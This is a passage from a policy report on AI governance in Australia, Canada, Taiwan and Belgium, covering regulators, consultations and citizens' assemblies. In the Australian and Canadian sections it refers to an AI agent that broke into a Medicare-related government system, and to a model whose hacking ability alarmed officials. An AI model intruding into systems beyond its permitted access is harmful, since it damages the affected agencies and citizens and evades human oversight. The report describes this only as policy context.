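*Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called the decision to drop the guardrails a major reversal. Other academics dismissed the plan's reliance on existing law as "false hope" and complained that the plan lacked measurable targets, according to QOSHE's *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025).

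Surveys suggest the decision was also unpopular. In a global study that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, 77% of Australians said AI needed regulation, and only 30% thought existing laws were adequate. Most people therefore did not share the confidence in existing law that the government expressed later that year. However, respondents were not choosing between the three options or weighing the costs, so the study does not show that they wanted these ten guardrails.

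Ministers replied that safety and growth were compatible. Charlton argued that the trade-off between regulation and innovation was smaller than people might think. The department had made a similar argument for the guardrails in 2024, but Charlton used it to present the institute.

### The reversal of 2026

The government began to change course before it knew about the Medicare breach. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised legally binding Australian Standards for AI, building on rules for data centres, because he was worried about national security and the pace of AI development (the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*). That month ministers also promised to legislate a digital duty of care, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026).

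The breach made frontier AI a much larger part of these plans. In October a committee with members from both main parties advised Albanese to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would have little effect unless companies wanted to train models there. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, wants to attract such training and sees copyright licensing as the main obstacle.

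On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to keep security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, notify the government of incidents, allow independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute, publish their safety frameworks and adapt as the rules change.

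These duties are stricter for frontier developers than the 2024 guardrails, particularly on incidents and outside testing, but they cover far fewer organisations. For example, an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants would have had ten new duties under the old proposal but has none under this one. Albanese did not announce a power to stop a release, which British MPs have asked their government to create.

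Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One is to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which is the difficulty in the Medicare case. They would still have to convince a court that the company's precautions were unreasonable, in a field with few settled standards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the people in charge should face criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

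This plan began inside the government, unlike the proposals of 2023 and 2024. The prime minister's department ran the review with other agencies, including Services Australia, whose handling of OpenAI's email was part of what happened. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that Australia had very good cyber protections, but nobody outside the government can check this without the findings.

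OpenAI has said that it supports mandatory incident reporting and will work with the government on the bill, which is due in Parliament in 2027. Until the bill passes, the next company whose agent breaks into an Australian system can again decide when to report it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models and investigating incidents. The institute could not hire many such people on its original budget.

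## Canada: a 30-day consultation on a national strategy

Canada came closer than Australia to passing a general law on AI. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also contained new privacy rules. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, which the government would have defined later by regulation. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session and all unfinished bills lapsed.

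Critics complained that the government had drafted the act without consulting the public. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, argues that officials should have learned from the reaction how much Canadians wanted a say on AI. Civil liberties groups recall a flawed consultation on the act. Both accounts can be right, because officials held most of their meetings about the act after introducing it.

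Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as AI minister and asked him to deliver a new national strategy two years early, according to Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism*. This time the government asked for the public's views on the strategy before drafting it.

### Thirty days and 26 questions

The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran an online survey from 1 to 31 October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists the survey's 26 questions under eight themes. Fourteen of the questions were about research and talent, getting industry and government to use AI, selling it, and helping Canadian companies grow, including one about what support would make those companies "own the podium".

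ISED asked three questions about safety and public trust, and three about security. It came closest to frontier AI when it asked about emerging security risks and how Canada could reduce them. It did not ask about AI systems that people cannot control, or about what the government should do in an AI emergency.

Many of the questions required specialist knowledge, such as how much computing capacity Canada needs under its own control and in what form. About 11,300 respondents gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six of the 26 questions each. They also had no draft strategy to criticise, whereas companies responding to Australia's consultation on mandatory guardrails could say which of the ten they opposed and why.

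Scassa points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. A trade association with policy staff can answer within a month, but a small charity may first need to consult its members. Solomon hurried because he wanted to publish the strategy by the end of 2025. He missed that date and then a second one in early 2026, and the strategy came out on 4 June, 216 days after the survey closed. Critics had asked for a deadline of 2 February, the day ISED ended up publishing its summary of the answers. Even with that extension, officials would have had four months to read the submissions before the strategy came out.

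### The task force

Alongside the survey, Solomon appointed 28 experts to an AI Strategy Task Force. He assigned each a theme and asked them to consult their peers and report within about a month. They eventually produced 32 reports. Because the task force worked while the survey was open, the experts could not draw on the public's answers, and people responded to the survey without a chance to comment on the experts' proposals.

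The members included professors, investors, a trade unionist, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and executives from Microsoft and the Royal Bank of Canada. One of the four people assigned to safety and public trust was Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. Pineau knows better than most which safeguards are practical, but Cohere would have to obey any resulting rules.

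No task force member came from a human rights or civil liberties organisation. At first, none came from Canada's Black communities either, although biased AI systems can do them particular harm. Scassa reports that the government hurriedly added a Black law student after a large group of Black academics protested. CUPE (2025), a public sector union, had a staff member on the task force but still wrote to Solomon in November that the tight timetable significantly limited meaningful engagement.

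The experts broadly agreed that Canada was strong in research but weak at turning it into products, and short of computing power and capital, according to *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, for which a reporter at the technology news site BetaKit read all 348 pages. They disagreed about regulation. Daniel Debow of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for growth, wanted light rules and told the government not to revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act, "red lines" for uses that are too dangerous, and an independent body to oversee the government's own use of AI.

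### Four language models and a summary

ISED received 64,600 answers and used language models for much of the analysis. Its staff ran the answers through a commercial survey tool, SimpleSurvey, to find keywords, topics and sentiment. They then used four models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to clean up the text and sort it by question, theme and sentiment. People checked the results at several stages, and ISED says the system put at least 90% of the answers in the right category. Officials drafted the summary partly from the models' output, sometimes word for word. They analysed the task force's reports in the same way.

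With an error rate of up to 10%, as many as 6,460 answers may be in the wrong category. Random mistakes would matter little, but if the models tend to misread sarcasm or unusual proposals, the summary will consistently leave those views out. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which kind of error is more common.

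Political scientist Blair Attard-Frost adds in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that respondents could not opt out of having a language model process their answers. Attard-Frost also asks whether personal data left the country, since three of the four models came from American companies. Solomon had already defended the method in December 2025, saying it complied with the government's rules on AI (Meridian Source's *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*).

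The summary's more basic weakness is that it gives almost no numbers. Officials wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talent and that worries about premature deployment were widespread, but they didn't report how many people held either view, so a reader cannot tell whether it was a majority or a few hundred people.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that the summary also hid disagreement among the experts. He ran the 32 reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the official summary. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian companies and cover technology that Canada does not control. The official summary presented trust as something everyone agreed on.

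Geist's comparison of one machine summary with two others is weak evidence by itself, but BetaKit's reporter, who read the reports without AI, also found that the proposals varied widely and sometimes conflicted. Scassa noticed a similar shift within the summary. In the main text, respondents ask for strict regulation, penalties and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. In the conclusion, officials report a "general consensus" in favour of certification, audits and public education, which a government can introduce without binding anyone.

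Still, ISED published the public's answers, without names, and every task force report, which made all this criticism possible. Scassa thinks other departments should do the same.

### BetaKit counts the words

BetaKit used the published answers to supply some of the missing numbers. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, its staff took four themes from the official summary and listed related words for each. The list for ethical harms, for example, included "ethics", "ethical" and "privacy". A short computer program then searched every entry for the listed words.

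| Theme | Share of entries with at least one keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as concerned about AI's harms as they were excited about its benefits.

The count can't support that conclusion, because a keyword shows the topic someone wrote about, not their opinion of it. A respondent who wrote that "ethics rules will strangle our start-ups" would count under ethical harms, and one who called the promised economic growth a fantasy would count under economic benefits. Many people probably mentioned both topics, so the two percentages do not represent separate groups.

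The results also depend on the lists, since a longer list finds more entries. ISED's questions influenced the vocabulary too. If a survey repeatedly asks about investment, industry and growth, people will use those words in their answers, whatever they think of them. This makes it more striking that "ethics" and its variants were the most common word family, although one question asked for research that was "ethically grounded".

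An advantage of BetaKit's method over ISED's is that anyone with the data and the word lists can repeat the count and get the same result. The count is most useful for showing that a subject came up often enough to deserve an answer. For example, more than a quarter of entries contained words about environmental harm, so officials could hardly dismiss the subject as the concern of a few activists.

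BetaKit also suggested that ISED had exaggerated the interest in productivity by listing the use of AI in industry and government second among its themes. This criticism is unfair because the summary follows the order of the questionnaire and does not rank the themes.

### The boycott and the People's Consultation

More than 150 organisations and individuals refused to take part. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published their open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, on its website in October 2025. The signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections, women's shelters, disability groups and many academics. They demanded a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a new survey without leading questions.

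The letter called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation" that would lend public legitimacy to a decision the government had already made. As evidence, the signatories cited Solomon's statement that he wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on harm prevention. They listed harms already occurring, such as sexual deepfakes, wrongful arrests, biased hiring and the energy use of data centres, and wrote much less about what future models might do.

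The government does not appear to have replied directly to the letter. It kept the deadline and the survey. The addition to the task force followed the separate protest by Black academics. When BetaKit later asked about the consultation, Solomon's office pointed to the published data and said the government continued to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups and regions.

Some of the signatories organised their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, which opened on 21 January 2026. People could send a basic submission, send a more advanced one if they had expertise, or hold a small community meeting (Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint*). The organiser Cynthia Khoo wrote to ministers that the consultation had run until 23 March and that the open letter by then had 275 signatories (message forwarded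 to a mailing list by Marita, 2026).

The People's Consultation on AI attracted 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of AI in the public sector and for openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Another group suggested taxing companies that profit from AI. Several submissions discussed the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account because of violent content but had not told the police.

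The People's Consultation gave participants almost twice as long as the official one and let them discuss the subject together, but they were also self-selected. Its organisers had publicly rejected the government's approach, so they were unlikely to hear much from Canadians who supported it.

The boycott kept its participants' arguments out of the official record, but their taking part would have changed the totals little. If BetaKit's entries are whole submissions, another 150 that mentioned only harms would have raised the share for harms from 34.6% to about 35.5% and lowered the share for benefits to about 35.1%. Harms would then have ranked ahead of benefits, so the original gap of one percentage point means little.

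### What self-selected answers can tell a government

ISED calls this the largest public consultation in its history, but even a large consultation can misrepresent public opinion when people choose whether to respond. Suppose a country has a million adults, of whom 800,000 are content with the government's AI policy and 200,000 object to it. If 0.5% of the contented people and 2% of the objectors respond, officials receive 4,000 answers from each side, and the country looks evenly divided. If ten times as many people in each group respond, officials have 80,000 answers, still evenly split. A random survey of 1,000 adults would usually put the contented share within about three percentage points of the true 80%.

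ISED's limited data on its respondents suggest that they differed from the Canadian population. Only 5% of those who gave their age were 65 or older, compared with roughly a fifth of the population. Of those who said where their organisation was, 7.6% named Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. About 2% were outside Canada. A member of parliament from Quebec proposed that the department hand over the names of all respondents.

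Pollsters can correct such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. ISED could not do this reliably, because fewer than three in ten respondents gave their age or location. Even with complete data, weighting would not have removed the main problem, which is that people with strong opinions or money at stake are more likely to respond than others of the same age and province.

ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* gives the share from information technology and cybersecurity as 35%, which could make it seem that ISED knew the sectors of more participants than it did. The percentage is based only on the 1,860 respondents who named a sector. The 645 who named information technology and cybersecurity were about 6% of everyone who took part.

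Surveys are a better guide to public opinion. The government's strategy reports that 34% of Canadians consider AI good for society and 36% consider it harmful, while half see it as a threat to humanity. BetaKit's two percentages are similar to the survey figures only by coincidence, since BetaKit measured the words people used.

An open consultation is better suited to finding arguments than to measuring support. One engineer who explains why a proposed safety test would not work helps officials more than a thousand people who say they favour safety. A nurse may describe a failure that nobody in the ministry has heard of. These contributions are useful even if the people who make them do not represent the public, and a random survey would probably miss them.

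This use of the consultation required careful reading of unusual answers, but ISED built its system mainly to find common themes. ISED says outside researchers suggested a way to look for meaningful minority opinions, but the summary does not label any opinions that way.

An open consultation also doesn't require people to set priorities. A respondent could ask for cheap computing, clean energy and strict rules for data centres without saying which mattered most. The White House had the same difficulty with the 10,000 comments it received earlier in 2025. A citizens' assembly requires its members, who are chosen by lot, to weigh such conflicts, but far fewer people take part. Solomon wrote in the strategy that he had taken "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted", but his consultation could not have shown that they wanted it.

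### Four demands and what became of them

Carney presented the strategy in Toronto on 4 June 2026. Its full text is ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All". It clearly includes some of what respondents and experts had asked for.

Many respondents asked for computing power under Canadian control, and the government agreed. It promised a public supercomputer and another C$700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing on Canadian infrastructure. It was also negotiating with private partners over large data centres that could provide 850 megawatts by 2030. But Carney and Solomon had advocated Canadian-controlled computing before the consultation began, so the responses may not have influenced the policy.

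The experts who wanted public money for promising Canadian companies got less than they asked for. Michael Serbinis, a technology executive on the task force, had proposed three investment funds worth C$9 billion in total. The government announced one fund of C$500 million, which may buy shares in AI companies. It also promised to buy more from Canadian firms, as several task force members had recommended.

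Respondents wanted trustworthy AI, enforced through independent audits, strict rules and penalties. The government accepted the aim but left out most of the enforcement. It promised a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, which will help buyers recognise trustworthy products, but did not mention penalties for developers without a certificate. It also promised new laws on privacy and online safety, including the safety of chatbots. Taylor Owen, a media scholar on the task force, had asked for online safety law to cover AI platforms and for a new commission to investigate harm. The government would not introduce the kind of general AI law that Wells wanted and Debow opposed.

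Writers, artists and musicians had demanded that AI companies ask for consent and pay before training models on their work. The government's 50-page strategy leaves this out and does not contain the word "copyright", although Solomon had promised the previous summer to address the issue (Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*).

### Dates for growth, none for safety

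The strategy contains C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*). Besides the money for computing and company shares, C$500 million will help regional agencies get businesses to use AI, and C$400 million is for health projects and health data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, about 2% of the total. The government had already announced some of the measures, according to *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Global Government Forum, 2026).

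The government set itself measurable targets for the economy but not for safety:

| Promise | Target or amount | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| More businesses using AI | From 12% to 60% | 2034 |
| New jobs through the use of AI | Up to 250,000 | 2031 |
| A public supercomputer | "World-leading" | 2031 |
| A larger AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | None |
| Certification of trusted AI | None | None |
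| Work with frontier AI companies on cyber and national security threats | None | None |
| Privacy and online safety laws | None | None |

CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described the strategy as light on timelines and details. The Conservative opposition and independent experts made the same complaint in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Ha (2026) made a similar criticism in the headline *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*.

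Protection against threats that nobody has yet seen is harder to schedule than a supercomputer, but the government could have said when it would open the certification programme or when the institute would publish its first evaluation. Without such dates, Parliament has no agreed point at which to question delays.

The government describes trust as the "north star" of its strategy, and argues that people will use AI only if they consider it safe. Canada ranked 42nd out of 47 countries for trust in AI in the study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. The need for trust is a stronger reason to adopt measures that customers can see, such as labels on AI-generated images, than to prepare for a rare disaster that most customers will never think about. The strategy covers cyberattacks and threats to national security from advanced AI, but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

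### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute pays for outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The strategy adds another C$50 million, but the government did not say over how many years it would spend it. If it spends the money over five years, the institute will have about C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap, which is more than Australia's institute has but much less than Britain's.

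With the extra money, the institute is to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models. If it publishes its results, Canadians may learn more from it than Americans learn from their own testing centre. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency who served on the task force, wanted the government to add security to the institute's remit. The government promised to work with frontier companies on security threats but did not say that the institute would lead that work.

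The institute has no statutory power to obtain a model. It can share the work with foreign partners, and the government says it is already collaborating with Australia's institute on evaluation and with Britain on AI safety. Canada also has unusually strong researchers to draw on. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and can monitor other companies' agents. The government promised to support such research but did not specify an amount.

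When something goes wrong, Canada relies largely on conversations with foreign companies. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Solomon met OpenAI to press for more openness and better safety measures. He also met Anthropic to discuss Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed the British government, and praised the company for limiting its release. A minister can express approval or disapproval, but the companies decide what to do next.

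### New bills since June

The government soon began introducing the laws it had promised. On 15 June, eleven days after the strategy, it introduced a bill that would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Around the same time, it also introduced a bill that would require social media platforms to keep out children under 16 (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026).

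The privacy bill, C-36, would allow fines of C$10 million or up to 3% of a company's global revenue. It was still before Parliament in mid-September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*). The government also plans a powerful regulator for both online safety and privacy (Global News, *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*). This regulator would resemble the commission Owen had proposed.

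These measures respond to concerns raised often in the consultation, especially privacy and children's safety. They do much less about frontier AI. If an AI agent broke into a Canadian government website, as one did in Australia, the strategy would not require the agent's developer to report the attack or let officials examine the model.

After the bills, the government's next step again concerned computing. On 25 November the department gave notice that Solomon would announce help for Canadian companies to build and scale AI (ISED's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026)). By then the government had not set a date for the certification programme or the institute's evaluations.

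## Taiwan and Belgium: citizens chosen by lot deliberate on AI

Taiwan and Belgium held events in spring 2024 with participants chosen by lot, whereas the more than 11,000 people who answered Canada's later consultation had all chosen to respond. The Taiwanese event dealt with false information, including deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), while the Belgian one covered AI in general.

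### How selection by lot works

Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in age, sex, region and sometimes education. A trade association cannot choose members to send, and a campaigner is no more likely to get an invitation than anyone else.

Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against the main options and can question experts. They then talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps confident speakers from dominating. Members of a citizens' assembly or panel finish by agreeing on a common text. Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree, but they fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussion so that the organisers can measure how their views changed.

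Inviting people by lottery reduces self-selection but does not remove it, because those invited choose whether to take part. About 7% of the people invited in Belgium volunteered, and fewer than 1% in Taiwan. Organisers can correct for age or region because they have population figures for both, but they have none for interest in AI.

### Taiwan: 447 people in one afternoon

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held its deliberative poll on 23 March 2024 with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It texted 200,000 random numbers from 111, the government's official number, and received 1,760 valid replies, according to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers selected people by age, sex and place of residence, and 447 attended. They also recruited about 50 digital professionals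 through companies and online networks rather than by lot.

Seven experts had reviewed the briefing booklet in February. On the day, participants watched two short videos and joined 44 online groups of about ten people. Instead of a human facilitator, software gave people turns to speak, limited their time, encouraged the quieter ones and produced a live transcript. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of eight specialists in fields such as computer science and law.

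The ministry set four topics. One was whether large online platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, to help users deal with those threats and to raise standards. Participants rated specific proposals from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as support.

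| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Platforms should teach users to recognise AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until someone corrects them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| The government should impose large fines for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
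| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Support for almost every proposal fell a little, but only the proposal on algorithms lost more than ten percentage points. The ministry does not explain why. Participants may have heard that publishing an algorithm helps people who want to manipulate it.

The last two rows show a weakness in the questionnaire. More than 85% of participants wanted platforms to bear the main responsibility, and more than 85% wanted the government to bear it. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they never had to choose between the two, although that choice was the first topic of the day.

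The share of participants who expected AI to improve their daily lives also rose, by 9.3 points to 76.5%, while the share who expected harm rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%. These results do not suggest that the organisers simply promoted AI to them. However, the ministry reports no comparison group of people who answered twice without deliberating, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the discussion.

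The organisers wanted about half the participants to need a computer or the internet at work, as in the Taiwanese workforce, but 92.7% did. Only 11.7% had no education beyond secondary school. The ministry weighted the answers by age, sex and region, which would not fully correct for either imbalance. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, called the method "as rigorous as a regular poll" in a talk published on archive.tw, but the make-up of the group does not support that.

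### Did the deliberation lead to a law?

On 17 April the Ministry of Digital Affairs discussed the results with AI companies. It says it invited Meta, Google and Microsoft, among others. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to the government's AI evaluation centre, but did not have to.

The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May (Taipei Times, 2024), and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July, 130 days after the deliberation. The Act requires advertising platforms to identify who placed and paid for an advertisement, and to disclose when it contains a person's likeness made with AI, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. In September the Ministry of Digital Affairs designated four foreign platform operators that had to comply (Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*), and it later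 fined Meta for breaking the law.

Tang gives the participants much of the credit. "We translated those ideas into law," Tang said in a later talk, and reported that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by more than 94% within 12 months. According to the website Cyber Ambassador Taiwan, the deliberation produced three measures with 85% agreement: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slowing down services that do not comply.

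The ministry's own account does not list those three measures among the proposals that participants rated. It says only that the bill matched public expectations. The government had also begun planning before it consulted the public. On 7 March, 16 days before the event, Tang told legislators that amendments to a cybersecurity law would let the government regulate large advertising platforms, according to the Taipei Times.

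The deliberation probably helped a bill that was already likely to pass. It gave ministers evidence of broad support for fines and suspensions, which is useful against powerful companies and in a legislature where no party had a majority. It is much harder to show that Taiwan would have passed a different law without the deliberation. The fall in scam advertisements is evidence that the law works, but it does not show whether the deliberation shaped the law.

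### Belgium: sixty people over three weekends

Belgium had more experience with such panels than most countries. Its German-speaking community has a permanent citizens' assembly, and since 2022 federal rules have allowed organisers to draw names from the national population register (Den Dooven, 2024). In the first half of 2024 Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers negotiate laws, and its foreign ministry used the occasion to hold a panel on AI.

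The organisers posted 16,200 letters in January and received 1,170 positive replies, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They took the addresses from a commercial database of three million residents, about a quarter of the population, so most Belgians had no chance of receiving a letter. They sent half the letters to less well-off people, who are less likely to accept, and deliberately chose many people under 25.

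This produced a better balance than in Taiwan. Of the 60 members, 47% had higher education, against a target of 41%. The organisers also made it easier to attend by paying each member €320, arranging childcare, providing hotel rooms for people who lived far away and letting everyone speak their own language. Only three members dropped out.

The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. On the first weekend, members tried out 15 uses of AI, in fields such as medicine and defence, and chose the themes they wanted to discuss. On the second, they worked out in small groups what they found desirable and undesirable. On the third, experts commented on their draft, and the members revised it and voted on each part.

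The final text has nine key messages, on work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position, global agreements and human oversight. Several are quite specific:

- The EU should treat deepfakes as a high risk, where its AI Act treats them as a limited one.
- People should take part throughout any important decision made with AI, and humans must remain responsible in war.
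- Willing countries should sign a global agreement first and let others join later, as they did with the treaty on landmines.
- A few companies hold too much power over AI, and a separate citizens' panel should examine this.

The members raised concentration of power, but none of their messages focused on biological weapons or on a model that escapes its developer's control. A panel that chooses its own themes tends to choose dangers its members have already heard of, and in early 2024 AI agents had not yet broken into other organisations' systems.

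### A warm reception and an election

The members presented their text on 25 May 2024. Prime Minister Alexander De Croo promised in a video message that the government would take it into account and invited them to his office, according to FPS Foreign Affairs, the foreign ministry. A European Commission official said the text would be useful to the next Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said the Act already covered some of the proposals but others, such as those on education, were new.

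The timing left the panel little room to influence policy. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met. Belgium voted two weeks after the ceremony, and De Croo's party lost heavily. The organisers had not promised that the panel would directly affect legislation. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the members produced a vision of what is desirable rather than a list of recommendations.

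Some later EU policy matches what the panelists wanted. They had named fake nude images as a harm of deepfakes, and the EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. But many others had demanded such a ban, and there is no public evidence that the panel influenced it.

### No assembly on frontier AI yet

No government appears to have held a citizens' assembly on frontier AI in 2025 or 2026. The closest examples dealt with other subjects. A European panel on fairness between generations, which produced 24 recommendations in autumn 2025, touched on AI (European Commission, *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*). The Brussels region's climate assembly for autumn 2026 brings together about 65 residents to discuss responsible digital technology (Hannaert (2026), *FARI participe à la quatrième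 Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore (2026) written with Tang, makes a more ambitious proposal for a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone gains most by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same. Outside evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But if the companies choose the evaluators and define the risks, rivals have little reason to believe the results, so the essay also calls for a witness that all sides find credible. It is unclear why the Chinese or American government would accept an assembly as that witness.

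### How a poll answer differs from a considered judgment

Without such an assembly, opinion polls are the best evidence of what the public thinks about frontier AI. In late September 2026, 64% of American adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 people with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

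Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. A YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June found majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Similar results from several pollsters using different samples measure opinion more reliably than the Belgian panel, because even a perfectly random group of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 points.

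The exact percentages depend more on the wording. When Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% chose it and 19% said the pace was about right. In the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone picked one of the three speeds, 27% said it was about right. Opinion may have changed in the seven months between the polls, but some of the people who call the pace "about right" probably have no firm view.

Polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge specific proposals, as Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without deciding how much slower it should go, who should enforce that or what they would give up for it. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters wanted careful development, but voters split almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress when asked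 who should oversee it.

Deliberation can reveal how firmly people hold an opinion. In Taiwan, 83% of participants initially wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms, but barely more than half did after an afternoon of discussion. Answers to most other questions changed little. An assembly is therefore most useful where a popular measure has drawbacks that people do not notice at first. Slowing down AI is probably such a measure, since it could delay medical research or help a rival country. Nobody knows whether the 64% would grow or shrink after three weekends of evidence.

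### Five objections

Citizens' assemblies cost more per participant than a poll or an online form. The Belgian fees came to at most €19,200, but the organisers also paid for facilitators, interpreters, catering and recruitment, and they did not publish a total. Meeting online, as in Taiwan, saves travel and accommodation costs, but the discussion is much shorter. Software may also reduce the work. The Belgian organisers had a version of GPT-4 summarise some recorded discussions, and the summaries largely agreed with the facilitators' notes, although some laptop recordings were too poor to transcribe.

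Speed is a more serious problem for frontier AI. The Belgian panel adopted its text 15 weeks after the letters went out, which is quick compared with passing a law but far too slow for an emergency. Even a supporter concedes in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that there may not be time for the ideal, in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a partial answer. An assembly could meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do in a crisis, such as when a government may shut down data centres that hospitals also use. Officials could then act within hours while respecting limits the public had helped to set.

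Technical knowledge alone cannot settle how much risk an AI model may carry, which British MPs found their government had not defined. Citizens can help by judging what benefits would justify the chance of an accident that experts estimate. Many people doubt that ordinary citizens can understand the technology well enough, and there are good reasons not to ask an assembly to design a test for dangerous capabilities. Taiwanese participants' average score on a knowledge quiz rose only from 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers. The Belgian members admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view on the economy, and one abstained from a vote because he had felt unable to contribute much to the debate.

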